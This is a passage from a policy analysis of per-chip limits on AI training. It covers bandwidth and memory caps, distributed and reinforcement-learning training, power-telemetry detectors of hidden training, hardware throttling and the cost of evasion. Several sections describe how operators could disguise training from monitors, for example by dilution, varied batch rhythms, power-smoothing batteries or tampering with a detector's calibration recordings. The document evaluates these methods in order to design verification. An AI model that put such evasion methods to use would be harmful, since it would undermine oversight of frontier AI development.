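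Users also benefit from fast links inside the pod. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user over 400 Gbit/s connections. With the much faster links in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200.

A rule that counts chips also weakens as chips improve. At the same utilisation, one of those 72-chip systems does about 40% more training in a given time than 128 H100s. A limit on the pod's total speed would not have this problem.

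### The burden on lawful users

Loading a model is the most obvious difficulty. At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1-405B into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting the operator switch to the fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. But the operator could also use the fast link to exchange training updates, and at 400 Gbit/s even an uncompressed 800-gigabyte update takes only 16 seconds.

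Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer procedure, in which the operator first sends the model to a server that the inspectors trust. The server checks that the operator may load the model, then passes it to the pod. Since loading requires data to flow only into the pod, the outgoing link could stay slow. But the operator has to trust the server with its model, and one of the main attractions of a bandwidth limit is that inspectors do not need such access.

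Estimates of the bandwidth that text services need differ widely. Clymer divides the text that Google processes each month among all its AI chips and gets about 20 KB/s for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents. He concludes that 100 KB/s per rack is close to the lowest limit that would not disrupt inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead consider 72 modern chips running at high speed, each handling up to 10,000 tokens per second, and get 1.4 MB/s. Clymer's average includes chips that were idle or doing other work, so it probably understates what a busy group of chips needs. The higher estimate exceeds both Scher and Thiergart's limit and the 1 MB/s limit proposed by Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Their proposal would let operators negotiate a higher limit if they can show that they need one.

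Images need more bandwidth than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, generating one image every two seconds produced up to 700 KB/s of traffic, below their limit but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's. Short videos produced less traffic because each one took the chips longer to generate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that images and video fit within the limit, but they used at most four chips. A pod of 128 chips generating images at the same rate per chip would need at least 20 MB/s, more than the 13 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training. Compressing the images would reduce the traffic, but a limit high enough for a busy image service could also allow training.

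Scher and Thiergart propose restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. This would keep the limit strict for most chips, but inspectors would have to know what each pod is for. The variety of lawful uses is one reason to combine bandwidth limits with other rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider bandwidth too complex and variable to be the main trigger for stopping a run. They would use operation counts as the primary measure and bandwidth for secondary checks.

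The burden also depends on where the limit applies. Rahman rates the burden as "extreme" for a cap on internet connections in general, meant to stop evaders from linking small pods in homes and offices. The average US connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s, so a general cap low enough to hinder training would affect millions of people who own no AI chips. A cap inside data centres would affect far fewer people, but it would not limit pods that inspectors have not found.

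## Changing the model or the training method to fit

An operator can also choose a smaller model or a training method that needs less communication. Either choice can somewhat reduce the model's quality, but the loss is much smaller if the operator can start from a strong existing model.

### Smaller models and longer training

A pod of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training takes about 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and their running averages, so the pod can train a model of at most about 91 billion parameters. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the ideal size for a run of 10²⁴ operations, so the memory limit doesn't hurt smaller runs. A run of 10²⁵ operations should train about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. If the operator uses the same computation on 91 billion parameters, the model needs about 18 trillion tokens.

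The extra data helps less and less, because a small model can absorb only so much. The Chinchilla researchers modelled a model's loss as

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. More data shrinks only the last term. Once that term is small, the loss barely falls further unless the model grows.

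Developers still deliberately overtrain models, using more data than is ideal for the model's size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Rahman notes that the computation used to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of that used to train it, so the saving can outweigh the extra training. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the ratio given by the rule. Rahman's modelled runs overtrain much more, and the share of computation they waste (1 − χ) rises quickly.

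| Training data, relative to the ideal for the model's size | Computation wasted |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2% |
| 7 times | 38% |
| 15 times | 55% |
| 26 times | 68% |
| 51 times | 79% |

A memory limit would be especially hard to meet with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, because the pod has to store every parameter, including those a given token does not use. At 14 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need 9.4 terabytes, about seven times what 16 H100s hold. An operator who had to give up this design would also lose its efficiency.

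The alternative is to split a large model between pods, which must then exchange compressed activations throughout the run. For a model split into eight parts across 2,000 pods, effective compute is 49% lower under Rahman's cautious assumptions about compression errors than under the best-guess ones.

Rahman's simulator uses splitting only for the two largest runs at 100 Mbit/s. The largest unsplit run performs the equivalent of 3.8 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, before the penalty for overtraining, on $441 million of hardware. The next larger run, which is split, performs 6.6 × 10²⁵ and costs $2.3 billion, five times as much for 1.7 times the computation. Rahman attributes the steep rise mainly to the low efficiency of using very many copies.

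### A threshold for memory

Governments and researchers have so far defined a large cluster by its computing speed alone. MIRI's draft treaty, which has the strictest definition, originally required owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Such a rule favours chips with a lot of memory for their speed. An A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its speed, so a group of A100s as fast as 16 H100s has about three times the memory and, at Rahman's prices, costs slightly less. A speed cap on each chip would have a similar effect, because an operator who buys more chips to make up for the cap also gets more memory.

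Rahman therefore proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, and MIRI adopted the change. Rahman estimates that it would have three effects:

- The largest model that fits in an unregistered pod would shrink from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.
- An evader would need about five times as many pods for a model of equal quality.
- A model of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more.

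The last two estimates probably describe different comparisons. Before the change, Rahman's cheapest run of 10²⁵ operations uses 34 pods and costs $31 million. A 50% increase would pay for about 57 pods of 16 H100s. Five times the original number, or 170 pods, would cost about $137 million, 4.5 times the original cost. The 50% figure therefore seems to be the increase for the same amount of computation, without accounting for the poorer model that results. If so, it understates the cost of an equally good model. MIRI had earlier written that the change nearly doubles the cost.

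The memory threshold would not affect several of Rahman's other runs, including the cheapest run of 10²⁴ operations and both of the largest runs, because they already use pods of exactly 1,280 gigabytes. The cheapest run of 10²⁵ operations also uses such pods if connections are 300 Mbit/s or faster. The memory threshold would also restrict new chips only slightly more than the speed threshold does. A pod of seven Nvidia Blackwell chips is just under the speed threshold, and the memory threshold would reduce the limit to six. The memory threshold would mainly remove the advantage of older chips and others with unusually large memory.

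Lawful users would notice little. Rahman finds that research workstations, ordinary eight-chip servers and rendering farms stay well below 1,280 gigabytes, although a server with eight Blackwells would exceed both thresholds. Evaders would need more pods, and therefore more purchases, sites and staff, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose them.

### Experts trained apart

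Some methods combine the copies only once, at the end of a run, rather than many times as in low-communication training. The operator copies a finished model, trains each copy on one subject, such as mathematics or programming, and then merges these "experts". The pods that train different experts exchange nothing before the merge, so a bandwidth limit does not slow them.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) tested several ways of adding mathematics, programming, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model. They averaged the model's scores across seven test categories.

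| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 |
| Averaging the experts' weights after full training | 6.5 |
| Averaging the experts' weights after lighter training | 36.9 |
| Training one model on each subject in turn | 45.3 |
| Keeping the experts separate inside one model | 49.1 |
| Retraining one model on all subjects together | 50.5 |

Plain averaging fails because the weights diverge too much during long separate training. The successful method keeps the experts side by side in each layer, and a small router sends each token to the most suitable ones. During training, each expert works alongside a frozen copy of the original model's layers, which limits how far it can drift. *FlexOlmo* (2025) used a similar anchor after finding that experts without one diverged too much to merge easily. After merging, Morrison and colleagues trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning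 data. This last step takes little compute, but it requires running the whole merged model, which is several times larger than the original.

The average scores differed only slightly, but in programming the merged model scored 49.9 and the retrained one 59.6. With both methods, scores for general knowledge and reasoning stayed close to the original model's, probably because the new data covered specialised subjects. The experiment therefore shows that separate training can add skills to a small model, but not that it can build general ability.

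Some skills also combine poorly. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes merging a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly. The merged model behaved like only one of them instead of switching between the two. Giving each branch a mixture of tasks made merging easier but reduced specialisation.

### Adapters and distillation

Adapters reduce communication by leaving most of the model unchanged. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind, the original weights stay fixed. For each table of weights W, with d rows and d columns, training produces two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and d columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. For each W, the operator trains 2dr numbers instead of d². If d is 10,000 and r is 100, that is 2 million instead of 100 million, and pods that train the adapter together exchange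 only 2% as much data.

Adapters also weaken memory limits, because the fixed weights need no running averages. At two bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes could hold the weights of a 640-billion-parameter model, seven times the limit for full training. The real maximum is somewhat lower, since the adapter and the intermediate results also take up memory.

However, an adapter can change the model only in a restricted way. This may be enough to adjust a capable model, but it severely limits one that starts from random numbers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their bandwidth limit may not stop adapter training. They leave open whether adapters could work for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Morrison and colleagues found a related weakness in their experts. Freezing all the shared layers greatly reduced performance, so they had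 to unfreeze those layers during the later stages.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single next token in ordinary text. Distillation mainly saves computation, because the student may need much less training. If the student's pods train together, they still have to synchronise.

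In 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 reasoning model. The student solved 72.6% of problems from a mathematics competition, while a model built from the same base but trained by large-scale trial and error solved 47%. Distillation therefore works very well at moderate size, but it requires access to a stronger model, and a student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it.

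Distillation also undermines any count of the operations behind a model. A chip processes the teacher's answers like any other text, so the student's total leaves out the computation that produced the teacher, even with the receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose.

### Reinforcement learning across continents

In reinforcement learning, a training cluster updates the weights while other chips generate the scored attempts the model learns from. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain why this suits slow links in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Pretraining calculates how to change the weights for each prediction, whereas reinforcement learning can make a thousand predictions for each such calculation. Most of the chips therefore run inference and send back only text and scores.

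They do need the latest weights, and sending them used to be a serious obstacle. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, put the transfer at 1.3 seconds over a fast data-centre link and 128 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, compared with about 45 seconds to generate the attempts. But they found that only about 1% of the stored weights change in each step, because most adjustments are so small that they disappear when the system rounds the weights to 16 bits. Sending only the changed weights cut the traffic 79-fold without losing any information.

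Ruan and colleagues tested this on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with chips in up to four world regions. Training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. The saving may well carry over to larger models, since a single step changed only 1.85% of the weights in a 72-billion-parameter model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a live run over the public internet that cut weight transfers more than 100-fold.

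Cursor, which makes programming tools, has already done this with a trillion-parameter model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it improved Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, using GPUs in three regions. Clusters in the US and Europe generated the attempts. They had no direct connection to the training cluster and downloaded each update from ordinary cloud storage. The whole model is about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, but the compressed updates were only a few gigabytes.

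A strict bandwidth limit would still slow such a run. Sending a 5-gigabyte update would take 5 seconds at 1 GB/s, 83 minutes at 1 MB/s and 11 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Over 800 steps, the length of one of Ruan and colleagues' tests, the transfers would take 46 days at 1 MB/s and about a year at 1 Mbit/s. The operator could send updates less often, but the model would then learn from attempts made with outdated weights. The training cluster also needs fast internal links, so the pod size still matters.

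Limits on arithmetic speed and total operations are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining, because generating text leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. A cap on arithmetic speed may therefore slow reinforcement learning less than pretraining, and a meter that counts operations records fewer of them per hour of use.

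Cursor's results suggest that training over such distances can work well. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, compared with 47.3% for Kimi K2.5, though part of the improvement came from further pretraining on code rather than reinforcement learning. The evidence from volunteer networks is weaker. Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2, whose developers ran its reinforcement learning on scattered computers, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether this was caused by distributing the training or by a flaw in the method that would also appear in a single data centre.

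### What a limit on pretraining misses

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that the leading developers were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and that doing so produced major gains in ability. In November, Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compared the resources needed for post-training with those needed for pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was moving out of most researchers' reach.

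Figures for reinforcement learning's share of training compute are rare. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, and that the open base model accounted for the rest. The 85% includes further pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. It may also be unusual, because Cursor specialised someone else's model instead of building its own. But it shows that a developer can use more than five times as much compute to improve a base model as its creators used to train it.

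Total training operations have also become a weaker guide to ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit that stopped every larger run would still have allowed most of that year's models from one of the leading developers.

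Pretraining still determines how much the later stages can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Small budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for weak pretraining. In a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also found that pretraining should receive the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning eventually falls again as budgets grow. The first paper's experiments were tiny compared with commercial runs, and the second paper's result comes from an analytical model of training, so neither gives a reliable percentage for frontier training runs.

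Cursor tested the same dependence by giving three copies of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of further pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. Copies that predicted code better before the reinforcement learning scored higher after it.

A limit that blocks large pretraining runs would therefore still restrict new base models, but it would not affect those already released. Kimi K2.5 is free to download, and Cursor brought it close to the leading models of early 2026 on programming tasks without repeating Moonshot's original training. The draft treaty addresses this by banning fine-tuning above 10²³ operations, a lower threshold than the 10²⁴ it sets for training. A chip could apply the lower threshold only if it could determine that the weights it received came from a finished model.

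Even Cursor does not expect to rely on other developers' base models indefinitely. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, at a site with the equivalent of a million H100s. An effective limit on pretraining would stop a project like that, and Cursor would have to keep improving base models that others had already released.

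## Mixing in other computation to hide training

A limit on one type of workload only works if the chip can recognise that type. For example, a rule might let a chip run a finished model at full speed but slow it down when it trains a new one. Operators can try to make training harder to recognise, which Seferis and Fist call masked work.

Operators can hide training using dummy work, dilution, masking or a combination of these. Dummy work is computation whose results nobody needs, which the operator runs only to change the chip's power use, memory use or timing. Dilution mixes training with dummy work or real jobs so that training makes up a smaller share of what the chip does. Masking makes the training itself look like another kind of work, such as answering customers' requests.

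### What dilution costs

If training can fill only a share s of each chip's time, the operator needs 1/s times as many chips to finish on schedule, just as under a speed cap. At s = 0.1, the 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need 290,000 chips instead of 29,000. With 29,000 chips, the run would take nearly three years. If the disguise also makes training less efficient, the two losses multiply. For example, a run that needs twice the usual computation and can fill only half of each chip's time needs four times as many chips to finish on schedule.

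Unlike a speed cap, dilution leaves the rest of the chip's time free for other work. An operator who fills that time with dummy computation wastes it and the electricity, so the cost multiple is 1/s. If the operator serves paying customers' requests instead, the multiple may be close to 1. A company with a million H100s could in principle spread the example run over every chip and give up only 3% of its other business.

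Spreading a run so thinly would be difficult because chips that train together have to be free at the same time, and each needs memory for its part of the new model as well as for the model it serves. Dilution is still much less of a burden for a large cloud company than for an operator who buys chips only for training. The burden on either depends on how low s has to be before the chip can no longer detect the training.

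### The energy that training needs

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction and is all that a finished model runs, takes about two. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes the other four. A training token therefore needs about three times the computation of a forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint. Training also uses about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens, and an operator can shift that energy use to another time or reduce it by training less, but cannot avoid it.

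This check exposes hidden training only if someone knows how many tokens the chip processed. An operator who trained on a million tokens could claim that the chip had read three million tokens for customers. The energy per operation also varies, which makes a false claim harder to detect.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much room. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied. An inspector who sees only the total energy has to accept anything up to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation. If the operator does the declared work for 1.10, the difference can power hidden work:

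hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (r_high − r_low) + E_spare) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. E_spare is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything except calculation. The hidden operations that used the least energy, at 8-bit precision, took 0.51 picojoules each, so about two hidden operations could go undetected for each declared one.

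Hidden work must also share the chip's time with declared work. In the worst case, declared work takes 42% of that time and hidden work takes 58%. An A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so hidden 8-bit work could reach 1.16 times what the chip can do at 16 bits in the whole period. If the hidden work uses 16 bits, as training on an A100 normally does, the figure is 0.66.

These upper bounds assume that every quantity takes the value most favourable to the operator, and that the hidden work multiplies only zeros, which no real training run does. But a schedule that Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. The 29,000-chip example assumes 40% utilisation, so a bound of 0.41 allows training at roughly normal speed. If the inspector can re-run the declared work under known conditions, the bound falls to 0.059. A hidden run would then need about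 seven times as many chips, if the A100 figures carried over to other chips. A power reading is therefore strong evidence only when someone can check the declared work, which a chip cannot do alone.

### Looking for the pattern of training

Changes in power use over time are more informative than the total. After the forward and backward passes, the chip updates the weights. This step, called the optimiser update, mostly moves data instead of calculating, so power use briefly dips. When many chips train together, their power use also falls each time they exchange gradients, about once a second. Inference has no optimiser updates, and a busy service handles a constantly changing mix of requests, so its power use usually lacks this regular pattern.

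A simpler test based only on how much arithmetic a workload does for each byte it moves to or from memory would not be enough to distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari compared workloads on this ratio and found that 101 of 286 setups that did no training fell within the same range as training.

Four studies from 2026 looked for these patterns in different places. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise AI training. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their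 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a power meter for a whole data centre. Its program follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) again measures the current into one H200, this time to check whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. Its detector learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different.

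| Study | Signal | Main result | Hardest test | False alarms | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection of unseen attacks designed with access to the detector | 3.06% | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection of diluted adapter training, or 98–100% with an extra rule | Extra rule set to add none on the original recordings | 28–69% of throughput |
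| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 87% of runs caught within a day | 1% per window, about 0.1% per run | 93–267% more computation |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | All 188 hidden episodes caught, but no operator adapted to the detector | One in 8.8 hours | Not measured |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a day-long run gives a detector far more evidence than a five-second window does, and because Kimpson's detector flags any kind of undeclared work.

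### New disguises are harder to catch

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises, measured how many got past the current classifier, then retrained it with the new examples. The original classifier, trained only on undisguised work, missed some disguises completely. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had been trained on.

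A regulator also needs to catch disguises that nobody has seen before. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving one family at a time out of the classifier's examples. It still classified the missing family correctly 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% when they included attacks designed by someone who could study the classifier. Those attacks were by far the most successful, fooling an existing classifier up to 94% of the time. Even after retraining on similar attacks, the classifier caught only 43–87% of new ones. A classifier built into millions of chips would be hard to keep secret and slow to update, so these attacks are probably the more realistic test.

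Disguised training on several chips was easier to catch, with detection of at least 99.6%, because the exchanges between chips are also recognisable. This is encouraging for a limit on frontier training, which always uses many chips. But the tests used at most eight chips, all in one machine, and models of at most 70 billion parameters. The disguises also used only a standard programming framework, and an operator with specialised low-level code could control the chip more closely.

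LoRA adapter training diluted with inference was the hardest disguise to detect in both studies that trained classifiers to recognise training. Adapter updates are short and easy to miss among other work. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98% by adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update. Since adapters probably cannot replace pretraining, this disguise would help someone improving an openly available model more than someone building a frontier model from scratch.

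Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, and none of the four studies lists it among its tests. In runs like Cursor's, the chips that generate the scored attempts never update the model, so a detector is correct to classify their work as inference. A rule that slows only training would leave most of the chips in the run at full speed.

### What the disguises cost

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training throughput by 28% to 69% relative to ordinary training of the same model. Disguised training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time, so the 29,000-chip run would need 40,000 to 94,000 chips to finish in the same time.

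However, after being trained on examples of the other disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the four methods. One of these was plain dilution, which cut throughput by about half. On this evidence, limiting training to about half of the chip's time is not enough to hide it. Unless the operator found a better disguise, training would have to take a smaller share, which would reduce throughput further. Nobody has yet measured the smallest loss of throughput needed to hide training reliably.

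Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising a training run's rhythm. Adding idle time at random slowed training greatly but evaded their detector in at most 24% of five-minute windows. The only method that evaded it more often varied the amount of work between updates. This kept the chips fully busy, but some updates used very large batches, and a model learns less per operation once batches exceed the critical batch size.

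They tested two versions of this method and measured the loss by training a small language model on a real A100. One version needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss. It hid training in 55% of the simulated windows, but the detector caught every run within six hours. The other version needed only 93% more computation and escaped detection in 73% of windows. Of its runs, 13% escaped for a full day, and for nearly all of those, the detector would probably never have raised an alarm.

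Whether a run was among the 13% that escaped depended on its rhythm, not just on luck, so an operator who understood the detector could try to choose a rhythm that worked. Hiding the run would then take 93% more chips, or about 56,000 instead of 29,000. After the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each method, the increase fell to 81%.

The overhead is uncertain at frontier scale. The model had only 30 million parameters, and the ideal model for a run of 10²⁶ operations is about 30,000 times larger. For the version with 267% overhead, a formula from McCandlish and colleagues predicts between 53% and 184%, depending on the critical batch size. Frontier runs tend to have larger critical batch sizes, so an operator whose normal batches were well below that size would have less overhead.

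An operator may also be able to hide training in ways these tests did not cover. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the power swings without slowing training, though it would cost money and waste some energy. Data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. Low-communication training could also weaken the signal, because pods that rarely synchronise need not keep the same rhythm. The meter would then record many small rhythms instead of one large one. Kimpson and colleagues limited their detector to chips that all work in step, so its detection rates may not apply to low-communication training.

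### Checking the work an operator declares

A detector that checks whether a chip is doing its declared work doesn't have to predict every disguise. Kimpson tested this approach with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector had no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

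The figure of one false alarm in 8.8 hours includes about 8.3 hours when the chip was idle. The chip generated text for less than half an hour without a false alarm, which is too short a test to rule out several false alarms an hour in a real service. The experiments also used a single model of 168 million parameters, whereas a cloud company runs many models under changing demand and would need recordings of each type of work.

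The operator could also tamper with the recordings used to set up the detector. The detector learns what is permitted from one set of recordings and uses a second set to decide how unusual work must be to trigger an alarm. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in the second set made it miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no visible sign that anything was wrong. An inspector therefore has to watch while the operator makes the recordings. The recordings also have to cover several days. In a smaller test, a detector set up with recordings from only one day flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

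### When a chip slows itself

A per-chip limit has to estimate what a chip is doing (detection) and act on that estimate (enforcement), and it can fail at either step. None of the four studies slowed down a chip.

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060 graphics card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). A modification soon restored full speed, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia had to reinstate the limit later that year.

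The modification was tampering, since it disabled the limit instead of disguising the mining. The episode is therefore evidence that weak protection fails quickly, but it provides little evidence of how well a chip can detect disguised work. Ethereum mining was also one fixed algorithm, which makes it much easier to detect than training.

Researchers have designed more resistant ways to slow a chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an A100 with built-in controls that restrict its fast internal memory. Cutting one of the restricted memory resources to an eighth of its normal level slowed language models by up to 80%, while most of the non-AI programs they tried slowed far less. Software cannot access the controls, which take effect almost immediately and need very little extra circuitry. But nobody has built them into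 a chip, and Ansari describes enforcement inside hardware as still largely theoretical.

Ma and colleagues leave detection to others, and the only AI workloads they tested were inference. Training uses much the same kind of arithmetic, so their controls would probably slow it too. For the same reason, a false alarm would slow a lawful AI service about as much as it would slow prohibited training.

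A human inspector can treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Kimpson compares this to nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly leads to further checks and does not by itself prove a violation. A chip that slows itself does so without any investigation, so every false alarm slows a lawful user's work.

At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip that checked itself every 30 seconds would wrongly flag lawful work about 88 times a day, assuming its errors were independent. If each false alarm made the chip 80% slower until the next check, it would lose only about 2.4% of its output. The problem is much worse for chips that have to wait for each other, because in a pod of 128 chips working on one job, at least one would be running slowly about 98% of the time.

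A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of work. Kimpson applied one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings, and it labeled every window in which a model was processing prompts as training. Another version mislabeled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one kind of hidden training. If chips used a classifier that made the first mistake, a company whose service mostly processes long documents could have all its chips slowed permanently, while its competitors noticed no slowdown.

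A limit on frontier training can react slowly, because such a run lasts for months. The chip could collect evidence for a day, as the data-centre detector does, before slowing down, and only about 1% of a 100-day run would escape the limit. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chip per day would slow 1,000 lawful chips every day in a fleet of a million. Somebody would have to review these cases and restore the chips' speed, so the limit would not be fully automatic.

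Correctly detecting training can also harm lawful developers. Universities and small companies train models far below any proposed threshold, but the chip cannot distinguish their work from a frontier run. A rule that slowed all training would slow theirs too, so they would need a licence or some other exemption, which an evader could then try to misuse.

### Why an outside meter is different

Self-monitoring also works only if the operator cannot change the chip's readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that manufacturers have not yet added. The chip would have to protect its readings from tampering, sign them so that nobody can substitute others, and verify the monitoring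 software each time it starts.

Monfared and colleagues tested an alternative for cases where an inspector can trust neither the server nor the chip. The inspector sends the chip puzzles and measures how long it takes to solve them, since a chip busy with other work responds more slowly. The delay indicates how busy the chip is, but the method uses considerable power and does not limit the chip's work.

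An outside power meter avoids forged readings because the inspector owns it. It can also pick up activity that the chip cannot measure. When Rahman and Tajdari connected a meter to a desktop computer's wall socket, several disguises showed up as heavy use of the main processor, which the graphics chip's own readings missed. Experiments with such meters help show what it takes to hide training, since changing the power pattern requires changing the work itself or adding equipment to smooth the power draw.

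The meter is still not a per-chip limit, because it cannot slow the chip. Somebody has to install it, protect it and act on its readings, so a regulator needs access to the data centre. The results for a whole data centre may not carry over to a sensor inside one chip, because the strong rhythm in power draw comes from thousands of chips pausing together to exchange data. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of a single A100 by only a few watts out of about 370.

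## Would the cost deter frontier training?

Per-chip limits could work as a deterrent if getting around them costs more than the forbidden model is worth. The argument depends on five claims:

1. Every workaround has a substantial cost.
2. Operators cannot combine workarounds cheaply.
3. The cost is more than the operator would pay.
4. A regulator can deny the operator the extra hardware, or at least notice it.
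5. The cost will not fall quickly.

Some workarounds carry only a small penalty. A company with two to four very large pods can probably train over slow links with a penalty of about 10% or less. A company with a large fleet can spread a run over chips that have unused budget and give up only a little of its other business. The penalty becomes large when a limit forces the operator into many small pods joined by slow links, which is the case Rahman's estimate covers.

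### The price of a run in small pods

Rahman considers an operator who trains for about two years in unregistered pods, each no faster than 16 H100s, over 100 Mbit/s home-grade connections. The table gives the cheapest hardware the simulator found for each run size. Run size excludes the penalty for training a model that is too small, while effective compute includes it. The sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

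The cost multiple in the last column is each price divided by the price of an ordinary H100 cluster that would produce an equally good model in the same time. By Rahman's figures, an H100 working at 8-bit precision performs about 5 × 10²² useful operations in two years. It costs about $50,000, including its share of the servers and network.

| Size of run (operations) | Comparable to | Pods | Hardware cost | Effective compute | Cost multiple |
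|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Strictest proposed ban (10²⁴) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 37 |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
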